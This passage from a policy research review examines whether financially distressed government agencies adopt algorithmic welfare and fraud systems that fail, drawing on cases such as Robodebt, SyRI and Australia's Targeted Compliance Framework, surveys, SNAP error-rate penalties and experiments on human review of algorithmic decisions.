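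Both formulas rationed care, so they are closer to the scarcity models of Moon and colleagues than to Robodebt. But those models assume that the score at least measures need. Flawed records in Idaho and a coding error in Arkansas undermined that assumption, and neither state found its problem until claimants went to court.

### American federal agencies during the staff cuts

In February 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. Elon Musk, who was leading President Trump's cost-cutting effort, was also publicly accusing the agency of paying fraudsters on a huge scale. In April it began running an automated fraud check on benefit claims made by phone. The following month the news site Nextgov reported, citing an internal document, that the check had covered more than 110,000 claims and found two that were probably fraudulent.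 Meanwhile, retirement claim processing had slowed by about a quarter.

Musk had said that 40 percent of calls to the agency came from fraudsters. The agency's own figure was that about 40 percent of the fraud involving changes to bank details was associated with phone calls. Musk, an adviser to the president, had overstated the base rate, p, but the agency had not. Fraud was so rare that nearly every flag would fall on an honest claimant, however good the software was. The harm was limited because the check delayed claims rather than rejecting them.

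The Department of Veterans Affairs was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs when a software engineer on Musk's team built an AI tool to identify contracts to cancel. ProPublica found in June 2025 that the tool read only the opening part of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth a tiny fraction of that. The engineer told ProPublica that he would not recommend acting on the tool's output without checking it. The case is a clear example of a distressed agency using barely tested software, though it falls outside the definition of an algorithmic system used here because the tool judged contracts rather than people.

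In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began a pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, and a clinician must approve each refusal. The department that runs Medicare shed thousands of staff in 2025. The payment terms resemble those of Robodebt's debt collectors, so the key figure will be the share of refusals that patients overturn on appeal.

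Distress explains less in these cases than it first seems to. The same administration ordered the staff cuts and promoted the tools, as the "automated austerity" argument would predict. The cuts may have made the tools worse by removing people who could test them, but that effect is hard to separate from the policy that produced both the cuts and the tools.

### France, Sweden and the SyRI system

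France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, gives households a risk score between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose whose claims to check. The scoring dates from around 2010 and covers about 13 million households. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published older versions of the code, and Le Monde and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed it. A low income, unemployment and receipt of a minimum-income benefit all raised the score. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to end the practice. The CNAF maintains that it uses the model to find errors, not fraud, and that staff carry out the checks. The main documented harm is that poorer families face more investigations, and there is no reliable count of wrongful debts.

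The CNAF, the fund that pays French family benefits, ran deficits of €1.8 billion in 2009 and €2.7 billion in 2010. Both fall inside the window set by the coding rule, although the CNAF is usually described as an ordinary agency in an ordinary year. The shortfall was in the money for benefits rather than the agency's running costs, and it came from a recession that hit public funds across Europe. It is therefore doubtful whether the CNAF should be coded as financially distressed.

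Sweden's Social Insurance Agency has used machine learning since 2013 to select claims for investigation, including claims by parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data on more than 6,000 people investigated in 2017 and reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. The data included about 1,000 people chosen at random, so the journalists could compare the model's choices with the actual distribution of errors. A government inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model. No obvious deficit or scandal preceded the adoption, but whether the agency was in distress remains unknown until someone checks its budgets for 2011 to 2013.

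The Dutch system SyRI compared records from the tax office, benefit agencies, municipalities and other bodies to find people worth investigating for fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that a separate foundation first replaced names and addresses with codes, then ran the combined data through a risk model. The foundation restored the identities of the people the model flagged and sent their details to the Ministry of Social Affairs for a second analysis. The risk models remained secret, but one published example of a warning sign was owning several garages and having had several cars, which might point to hidden wealth.

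Oversight of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud, failed at first and worked only years later. In 2014 the data protection authority and the Council of State both warned that the rules barely limited what data the government could collect. The government largely ignored them, and parliament had adopted the legislation without debate. Six organisations then sued. In 2019 De Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. The harm was an unjustified intrusion into private life, and SyRI is not known to have produced false debts on a large scale.

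Secrecy usually protects an agency in court. *Beyond Explanation* found that challengers won only 1 of the 11 decided lawsuits in which they got no access to evidence about the algorithm, compared with 101 of the 109 in which they got some. The challengers who got evidence may have had stronger claims from the start. In the SyRI case, however, the state did not explain the model even to the judges, and this secrecy counted against the state.

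The Ministry of Social Affairs is hard to code. Parliament changed the law on SyRI in 2013, the year of the uproar over Bulgarian fraud, but that uproar concerned the tax office. The coalition's target of saving €180 million a year from welfare fraud did involve the ministry, but it dates from 2010, which is just outside the window, though a four-year window would include it.

### Australia after Robodebt

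The Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as job applications and appointments. Private employment companies set most of the tasks and record many of the failures. Someone with five demerits can enter a penalty zone, where the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation, with no payments for at least four weeks.

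Until April 2022 the law said officials "must" cancel the payment at that point unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed the word to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. But the software still cancelled the payment automatically once an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of people in the employment service.

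The error arose from a misunderstanding within the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), policy staff thought the department's lawyers knew that the process was automated, while the lawyers thought policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, asked about the change in April 2021 and said a discussion was "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill would merely support existing practice, and Services Australia apparently did not pursue the matter. Neither agency's quality checks caught the problem, partly because both agencies assumed that the automated process was lawful.

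This failure differed from Robodebt in that the Ombudsman did not find that anyone had concealed the method, and no savings target seems to have depended on the unlawful cancellations. The 2022 law also provided a safeguard that Robodebt had lacked, by requiring DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering fairness, transparency and human rights. DEWR drafted one but put it off after the Robodebt royal commission reported in July 2023, because it wanted to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions.

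Two months after the commission reported, outside lawyers advising on another matter warned DEWR that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until July. This response was slow, though faster than the response to Robodebt. The Ombudsman considered that DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers.

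Later reviews found wider problems. The consulting firm Deloitte reported in mid-2025 that the computer system had become increasingly unstable and that it could not vouch for the system's decisions. Its review covered only DEWR's own software, not human decisions, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). The review itself had to be corrected after a university researcher found that it cited works that did not exist, and Deloitte acknowledged having used generative AI. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR for not following its own review procedures. DEWR published further corrections in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

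By December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,964 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses the agencies had caused. That month the government set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

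Two of the paused powers resumed on 26 October 2026. Officials can again suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work, and cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to. DEWR expects the remaining powers to resume in early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, its secretary, Simon Duggan, argued that the department has a duty to run the system as parliament enacted it. He made the restart conditional on system tests, changes to the software and better guidance for decision-makers.

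Welfare and legal groups replied in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They said DEWR had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions, people routinely waited more than three hours on its phone line to dispute penalties, and the Digital Protections Framework was still a draft. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman has acknowledged concerns about this larger group but has not confirmed the number.

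The groups also say that officials cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules that have now returned. If so, DEWR has first restarted the penalties that affect the most people. Its specific promise of more human decision-making applies to the penalties that are still paused, which affect far fewer. An independent review of a random sample of the new cancellations would do more to settle this dispute than further assurances from the department.

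It is unknown whether DEWR was in distress at adoption. The Robodebt scandal fell within the window for the 2022 change, but it mainly threatened Services Australia and the ministers responsible for that scheme. Arena's *Social Coercion After Robodebt* explains the penalties without relying on distress, arguing that they followed from the system's normal operation because contracts tying the employment companies' income to "engagement" gave them a reason to maximise appointments and reports. High rates of overturned company decisions, which the Ombudsman also found, are consistent with this.

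### Looking for a distressed agency that did well

Britain's Universal Credit Advances Model is the closest comparison. The benefits department began using it in 2022, after overpayments reached a record level during the pandemic and members of parliament criticised the department's controls. Such criticism is routine, and it is debatable whether it threatened the department. The model outperformed random selection but flagged too many older claimants and foreign nationals.

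American states are another possible comparison. In 2023 they had to recheck the eligibility of more than 90 million people on Medicaid, often with too few staff. They first had to try to renew each person's coverage automatically from existing records. This data matching works in the claimant's favour, because the state renews coverage if the records agree and only requests documents if they don't. Yet in September 2023 the federal government announced that nearly half a million people in 29 states and Washington DC would regain coverage they had wrongly lost. The software had assessed whole households together, so a child who qualified could lose coverage because of a parent's file. Most states had built these systems years before the staff shortages.

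Indiana's repaired system had a low error rate during a recession, but the state was fixing a disastrous earlier version, and the figure covers only food stamps. The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, kept up its core tasks through deep cuts, but the auditor assessed the agency, not an algorithmic system. Amsterdam's decision to drop a welfare fraud model after a pilot was a good outcome, but it was not a successful adoption, and the city was under no obvious strain.

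No documented case is known to combine clear distress at adoption, an independent check of accuracy and a good result for claimants. This is only limited evidence against distressed agencies, because the agencies here that were not in distress have no clear success either.

### The cases side by side

Only the Dutch tax office, Michigan, Idaho and the US Social Security Administration were clearly distressed. We can't confidently say that any of the other agencies were not, because that would require a search of budgets and newspapers that nobody has published.

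The type of harm corresponds more closely to how an agency used its software than to how distressed the agency was. In France, Sweden and Britain, and with SyRI, the software selected people for checking, and the documented harm is mostly needless or unequal investigation. In Michigan, Idaho, Arkansas and both Australian schemes, the software's output cut or stopped payments or created debts. The Social Security Administration was in severe distress, but its fraud check only delayed claims. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework stopped people's income, although there is no clear evidence that the agency was in distress when it adopted the system. The Dutch childcare scandal is the main exception, because the model only selected people for checking, but they were then subject to a legal rule with ruinous consequences.

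Distress could still make agencies more willing to fully automate decisions. Testing that would require records of agencies that considered full automation and rejected it.

A question mark in the table indicates a doubtful coding.

| Case | Distress at adoption | Oversight | Overclaiming | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Financial unknown; political ? | Weak: officials misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman | Yes | 381,000 people refunded |
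| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Financial yes; political ? (depends on adoption date) | Weak: the highest benefits court upheld the strict rule | Yes for the 2011 fraud target; ? for the risk model | 43,753 parents recognised as victims |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Financial yes; political ? | Weak until 2015 | Unknown | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed |
| Call centres, Indiana | Financial ? (surplus by signing) | Weak ?: federal approval, but one bidder and no vote | Yes ? | Wrongful food stamp denials rose to 13% |
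| Care budgets, Idaho | Financial yes | Weak until a court ordered disclosure | Unknown | Arbitrary budgets for up to 4,000 people |
| Care hours, Arkansas | Unknown | Weak: no proper public notice | Unknown | Care cut, including for hundreds through a coding error |
| Phone fraud check, US Social Security | Financial and political yes | Unknown | Yes, by a presidential adviser | Retirement claims slowed by about 25% |
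| Family benefits score, France | Financial ? (benefit fund deficit) | Weak ? | Unknown | More checks on poorer families; wrongful debts unknown |
| Fraud model, Sweden | Unknown | Weak ?: agency disputed its inspectorate's criticism | Unknown | Unequal investigation |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Political ? | Weak, until a court struck down the law | Unknown | Breach of privacy; no known false debts |
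| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | Unknown; political ? in 2022 | Weak: almost ten months from warning to pause | None shown | 964 people unlawfully cut off; more ? |
| Universal Credit Advances Model, Britain | Political ? | Stronger: audits and random samples | None shown | Too many reviews of older and foreign claimants |

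## Surveys and case collections: does distress predict adoption or failure?

The twelve cases compared above are too few to show whether distress makes failure more likely. Larger samples could help show whether agencies under pressure buy more algorithmic systems and whether those systems fail more often. Several surveys cover adoption but rarely measure budget pressure, and the two main collections of cancelled and contested systems do not measure it.

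### Tight budgets and the decision to buy

In the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025), English councils most often cited lack of funding as a barrier to using AI (62 percent), followed by lack of staff skills (56 percent) and lack of staff capacity (52 percent). The survey received answers from 104 councils, a response rate of 33 percent.

American officials put less weight on money. For *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, ICMA, an association of local government managers, received 635 responses in spring 2024 but gives no response rate. Of those who answered the question about barriers, 39.5 percent put insufficient funding among their three most urgent, while 76.5 percent chose poor understanding of AI and 53.3 percent chose too few trained staff. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports a similar order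 among 35 self-selected respondents, mostly from small Pennsylvania municipalities. Half cited a lack of staff expertise and 38 percent cited budgets.

These answers suggest that a shortage of money prevents agencies from adopting AI more often than it prompts them to, but the evidence is weak. About 95 percent of the English respondents were already using or exploring AI, so a lack of funding had not stopped them altogether. A council with healthy finances can also say it has no money for AI.

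The surveys also mostly concern generative AI and consumer tools rather than systems that score risk or issue debt notices. Of the English councils using or exploring AI, 83 percent had adopted generative AI, which writes text or makes images, but only 20 percent had adopted predictive AI, which would include risk scores. In *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State and concluded that many local governments already use consumer AI tools. A town's use of a chatbot is weak evidence of whether a deficit would lead a welfare agency to automate its debt notices.

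Two studies used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. *Mapping Territorial Disparities in Artificial Intelligence Adoption Across Local Public Administrations* (Clim, Man and Oncioiu, 2025) covers 347 German municipalities, 36 percent of which had adopted at least one AI tool. Each additional percentage point of IT specialists on the staff was associated with a 5.6-point higher probability of adoption, and each additional unit of average local income with a 3.4-point higher probability. The model predicts an adoption probability of over 72 percent for a typical well-resourced western municipality and 19.5 percent for a remote rural one.

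This supports the argument that agencies need spare resources to adopt new software. But the income figure measures how well off residents are, and a rich town can still run a deficit. A chatbot also counts as adoption, and Clim and colleagues had to estimate some of the missing data.

*From Readiness to Public Value* (Kadarla, Jonathan and Perjons) surveyed officials from 30 Swedish municipalities, recruited through direct approaches and referrals. Support from leaders predicted adoption (p = 0.043), but the budget allocated to AI did not (p = 0.422). The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none really existed. With 30 municipalities and three predictors, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. An AI budget is also a poor measure of distress. Officials in the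 survey still described tight budgets as an obstacle, and one said that AI projects often lost out to immediate administrative needs.

By contrast, *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal register of AI systems, found that departments repeatedly justify their systems as a response to staff shortages, procedural burdens and heavy workloads. But these justifications don't show that such pressures led to adoption, because every purchase needs a justification and a department with plenty of staff could give the same one.

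Both patterns could be real, because staff shortages make automation more attractive while tight budgets make it harder to buy. An agency can avoid this conflict with a fraud or debt system if it can present the system as paying for itself, as the Dutch tax office did with its extra checks. Ordinary AI tools are harder to justify this way, and only 21 percent of the English respondents reported cost savings. Distress may therefore discourage agencies from buying most software but attract them to systems that recover money from claimants. This is still a hypothesis, because no survey here separates the two kinds of software.

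### Sixty-one cancelled systems

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and civil society groups for examples, and searched news reports and official documents. By September 2020 they had found 61 cases, including Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI. Of these, 33 were in North America, 11 in continental Europe and its neighbours, 10 in the United Kingdom and 7 in Australia and New Zealand.

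They then coded the reasons for each cancellation. A system could have several, and the most common were these:

| Reason for cancelling | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
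| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

Redden and colleagues write that agencies often adopt these systems while facing cuts and trying to meet public need. But they coded why each of the 61 systems ended, not the state of the agency's finances when the system began, so the study cannot show how many of the systems distressed agencies adopted.

A system can also be cancelled without having failed. Eighteen of the cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition in cities that may never have used it. Agencies dropped another three systems during development and nine after a pilot. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for instance, piloted predictive policing software, invited an independent review and decided not to continue, which is how good oversight should work. The 19 legal actions include nine city council votes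 to ban a technology. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which succeeded.

That leaves 31 systems that governments cancelled after putting them into use. The whole collection includes only 12 systems for detecting welfare and benefit fraud. It also leaves out harmful systems that agencies kept running, such as Sweden's benefit fraud model.

### What 168 legal challenges record

*Beyond Explanation* covers 168 legal challenges to public and private sector algorithms in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025. Challengers won 93 percent of decided cases when they got evidence about the algorithm and 9 percent when they did not. Wins include judgments, court orders, regulators' findings and settlements of at least $50,000, so Michigan's settlement would count.

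The 84-point difference probably exaggerates how much the evidence helped. A single researcher coded every case, and recorded borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the algorithm and as no access if their claims stayed general. Vague claims tend to lose anyway, so this rule alone creates some of the association. Lawyers also turn away cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong. The paper acknowledges these selection effects and does not argue that access caused the victories. One of its tables lists eight unsuccessful cases with access, while another lists seven. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still undecided.

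The collection does not record whether the organisations were short of money, but it shows how much the public record of failures depends on who brings a case. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their decided cases. The only challenge that succeeded without evidence concerned California's unemployment agency, which reversed mass lockouts of claimants in 2021 after public outcry and pressure from legislators.

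### What a list of failures leaves out

Studying only failures is called selection on the outcome. Suppose agencies adopt 100 systems, 80 of them under budget pressure, and 10 percent fail both with and without that pressure. A researcher who collects only the ten failures will find that eight were adopted under pressure, although pressure did not affect the failure rate. To discover this, the researcher would also have to count the systems that worked, 72 of which were adopted under pressure.

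In general, let s be the share of all systems that agencies adopt under pressure. Let R be the failure rate under pressure divided by the failure rate without it. The share of failures that come from agencies under pressure is then

sR / (sR + 1 − s).

If agencies adopt 80 percent of their systems under pressure, those systems will account for 80 percent of failures if pressure has no effect, and 89 percent if it doubles the failure rate. A collection of a few dozen failures could not reliably tell these apart. But if agencies adopt only 40 percent of systems under pressure, and those systems account for 80 percent of failures, then pressure multiplies the failure rate by six. The same list of failures can therefore fit no effect or a very large one, because nobody has measured what share of systems agencies adopt under pressure.

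Adding successful systems to the collections would not remove the bias if distressed agencies attract more scrutiny. Suppose 50 systems come from distressed agencies and 50 from others, and five fail in each group. If reporters and auditors watch the distressed agencies more closely, they might uncover four of the five failures there but only two of the five elsewhere. Distressed agencies would then appear to fail twice as often. Press attention does matter, since of the 31 systems in Redden and colleagues' collection that governments cancelled after use, 17 had received investigative or critical coverage. The bias could also run the other way, because distressed agencies may keep poorer records and cuts to legal aid would leave fewer people able to expose their mistakes.

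Hindsight, which the coding rule guards against, can by itself create a false link between pressure and failure. Suppose 50 of 100 systems come from agencies under pressure, and 10 percent of systems fail with or without pressure. Five of the ten failures and 45 of the 90 successes then involved pressure. After a scandal, investigators read everything about the failures and report pressure in seven of the ten, including two where they mistook ordinary budget talk for a crisis. The successes get only a quick search, which finds pressure in 27. Solely because of this uneven scrutiny, agencies under pressure now seem to have failed in 7 of 34 cases, or 21 percent, and the others in 3 of 66, or under 5 percent.

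### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start with systems whose results nobody knows yet:

1. List every algorithmic system that a group of governments adopts over several years, along with proposals they reject, to test whether distress encourages full automation.
2. Code each agency's distress with the two-year rule described earlier.
3. Record whether the software selects people for checking or decides what they owe.
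4. After three years, have independent reviewers check a random sample of adverse decisions from every system, including those that nobody has complained about. Count a system as a failure if the share of wrong decisions exceeds a limit set at the start, such as 10 percent.
5. Compare failure rates between distressed and other agencies that are of similar size and use their software in the same way.

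The study should record court rulings separately, because they depend on someone suing.

Many algorithm registers are incomplete or do not exist, which makes it hard to find the systems. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, explain that agencies and councils in New South Wales had no specific duty to report their automated systems. The researchers surveyed departments, most agencies and all 128 councils, then searched public documents separately. The two methods gave different results, and the researchers call their findings a mapping, not a count. Voluntary registers could be the least useful for studying distressed agencies, because an agency that has lost staff may be the least likely to fill one in. A study of whether distress predicts adoption or failure would need a register that the law requires agencies to complete, or a search of procurement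 records.

Measuring distress before an agency adopts a system is more practical. The Michigan Public Policy Survey has covered all of the state's local governments since 2009 and gives each a fiscal stress score on a 10-point scale. In spring 2025, 1,328 of the 1,856 governments (72 percent) responded. *Smaller and more rural Michigan local governments are struggling with increased fiscal stress* (Fitzpatrick, Horner and Leiser 2025) reports that 56 percent scored 4 or lower, which indicates relatively good fiscal health. Researchers could look up a township's score from before it bought a system, but they should check it against audited accounts because the scores rely on what officials report. The survey also leaves out state agencies, including the one that ran MiDAS.

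The study would have to be large. If 10 percent of systems fail at comfortable agencies and 20 percent at distressed ones, researchers would need about 200 systems in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 10 and 15 percent, they would need nearly 700 in each. Checking 100 decisions from each of 400 systems would mean reviewing 40,000 files. That would be expensive, but Robodebt's planners expected to carry out more than 20 times as many reviews.

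Even this study could not rule out the "automated austerity" argument that one policy causes both the shortage and the harm. Comparing agencies whose financial pressure differs for reasons unrelated to their software would give stronger evidence of cause.

### The food-aid penalty as a natural experiment

An American law of July 2025 may provide something close to this. The federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), while the states run the programme. From 1 October 2027, states with high payment error rates must pay part of that cost. The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of benefits. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, put the national rate at 10.62 percent for the 2025 financial year (USDA 2026). According to CBPP, a research institute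 that studies budget policy, overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points of this.

Brookings, another research institute, has counted the states in each band on the basis of their 2025 rates:

| Error rate in 2025 | State's share of benefit costs from October 2027 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
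| Above about 13.3% | None for at least a year | 6, and Washington DC |

For a state that pays out $1 billion a year in benefits, an error rate of 5.9 percent costs nothing, but a rate of 6 percent costs $50 million. In *Is This Working?*, Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues estimate from past error rates that states will together face an additional $10 billion a year in costs.

The bands could still change because states can use their 2026 rate instead of their 2025 rate for the first year, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive. The department should publish rates for the 2026 financial year, which ended on 30 September, in mid-2027 if it keeps to its usual schedule. The delay for the states with the highest error rates lasts until the 2029 financial year, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). States whose 2026 rates are also that high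 could have until 2030.

There is some evidence that states are buying AI in response. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, published in Newsweek in late 2026, reported that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia had invested in software that uses AI to flag possible problems in SNAP cases. Nevada's supplier, SAS, cited the 6 percent rule when it announced the sale. SAS was also one of the companies that claimants sued over MiDAS. In its marketing, SAS warns states of "budget-busting penalties" and possible cuts to schools and health care.

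Three states are too few to show a pattern, and Nevada's error rates have historically been well below the national average. A better source would be a spring 2026 survey of all 50 state SNAP agencies by the Urban Institute and APHSA, which represents state human services agencies. The survey covered investments in technology and data, and found that states were developing tools to detect errors early. Researchers could compare each state's answers with its 2025 error rate. That rate is a good baseline because, as APHSA points out, it mostly reflects how states worked before the law passed.

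If the penalty drives adoption, states whose 2025 error rates would have required them to pay 15 percent of benefit costs should buy more AI tools than states with rates below 6 percent. A sharper test would compare states just above and just below a cutoff, because error rates come from samples of cases and chance partly determines which side a state falls on. The largest contrast is at about 13.3 percent, where a state just below the cutoff must pay 15 percent of its benefit costs in the first year and a state just above it pays nothing that year.

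But there are only 50 states, and few are close to any cutoff. States that have so far escaped the penalty are also at risk, because next year's rate could put them over the cutoff. Route Fifty's *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates* (2026) described state leaders in April as scrambling to change their systems. If nearly every state buys something, the comparison will show little difference, even if the law caused all the purchases.

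The penalty also mixes two possible causes of adoption, a shortage of money and an incentive to find errors. Even a state with a large surplus would have good reason to buy error-detection software if it could avoid a $50 million bill. To isolate the effect of distress, researchers would have to compare states that face similar penalties but have different budget reserves.

Studies would also need to measure harm separately from the error rate. In Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), Proof News reporter Rebecca Plevin warns that automating the search for errors carries risks in a programme where accidental mistakes are common. One risk is that the error rate covers benefits that states pay out, so wrongly turning away an eligible family does not raise it. A state could therefore improve its rate by demanding more documents and refusing doubtful applications.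 To detect this, studies would need to compare wrongful denials and closures, which rose sharply under Indiana's call centres.

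## Experiments and audits: do human review and advance testing catch errors?

Surveys and case collections cannot show whether a safeguard works, because agencies that adopt it may differ in other ways from those that do not. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people or cases to different conditions. Researchers have run many experiments on human review, the usual remedy for a faulty system. The fullest evidence on testing before launch comes from Amsterdam, which spent four years preparing a welfare fraud model and then abandoned it.

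### How good a reviewer has to be

Human review did not save Michigan, which later reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings that an investigator had helped to make. Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the task is. In the earlier example, a system flagged 650 claimants, of whom 490 were innocent. Suppose officials review every flag, clear a share r of the innocent people and never clear a cheat. The false accusation rate is then

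490(1 − r) / [490(1 − r) + 160].

If 75 percent of flags are wrong and officials catch half of the wrong ones, 60 percent of the remaining flags are still wrong. If they catch nine out of ten, the share is still 23 percent. To bring it below 10 percent, they would have to catch more than 96 percent of the wrong flags.

### Do officials defer to the machine?

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the studies of 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, so these two studies did not find automation bias.

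The study of 904 people also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal and found neither bias. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also be more careful than the earlier participants.

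This design tests whether people trust a machine more than an expert, but it does not measure how often they catch bad advice. Reviewers who followed both the machine and the expert too readily would show no automation bias and still approve many false accusations.

In the experiment *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Reviewers like this will correct errors that look wrong to them but not errors that confirm their suspicions, so they are a poor safeguard where staff already distrust claimants, as many did in the Dutch benefits scandal.

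Training may help reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point changed their answers much less often than members of the public after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets also responded more to how confident the advice was than to its source. The study did not test whether their training was the reason. If reviewers rely on stated confidence, an agency that overstates its system's accuracy weakens its own human review.

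Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where participants have reason to hurry and no stake in the answer. Three others tested experts on realistic work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks that suited them.

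People often fail to catch an AI's errors in the cases where their judgement is most needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions where human judgement mattered most, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. The AI's help made participants more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it had got wrong. When participants saw the AI's answers directly, they adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

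The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. An agency therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will perform as well as those in a published study, and has to measure how many errors they catch.

### What caseworkers do with a score

The best trial with working officials comes from American child protection, where teams have minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether teams of about five could consult an algorithm's score in 4,681 cases in one county. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore it but consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

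Children had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams could see their scores, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall and did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest the tool saved them from searching through family histories and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have produced worse results than the workers did.

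This is strong evidence that officials can improve on an algorithm, and that a score can help people with little time. But the workers met in groups, had information that the algorithm lacked, and had to make their own decision. An official who works alone and is only asked to approve a debt the system has already calculated has none of these advantages.

How workers treat a score also depends on its value. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. In a fraud system, high scores lead to accusations, so reviewers may be least sceptical about the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

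*Routinized Deference* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. It uses American child protection records from 2010 to 2023 to compare changes in places that adopted a screening algorithm with changes elsewhere. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper argues that workers short of time default to the algorithm's recommendation, but the study did not vary how much time workers had. The fall might also reflect less thorough investigations or a stricter standard of proof. The results could still be compatible with Grimon and Mills's, since a carefully supervised trial may go better than ordinary use.

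### Workload and time pressure

None of these experiments with officials varied their workload, which is a serious gap. An agency that has lost staff will give each reviewer more files, so the most relevant experiment would also increase reviewers' workload.

*Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring people's reliance on AI, cites three studies of time pressure in other settings. In one, an experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice from the AI led them to abandon a correct estimate in 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

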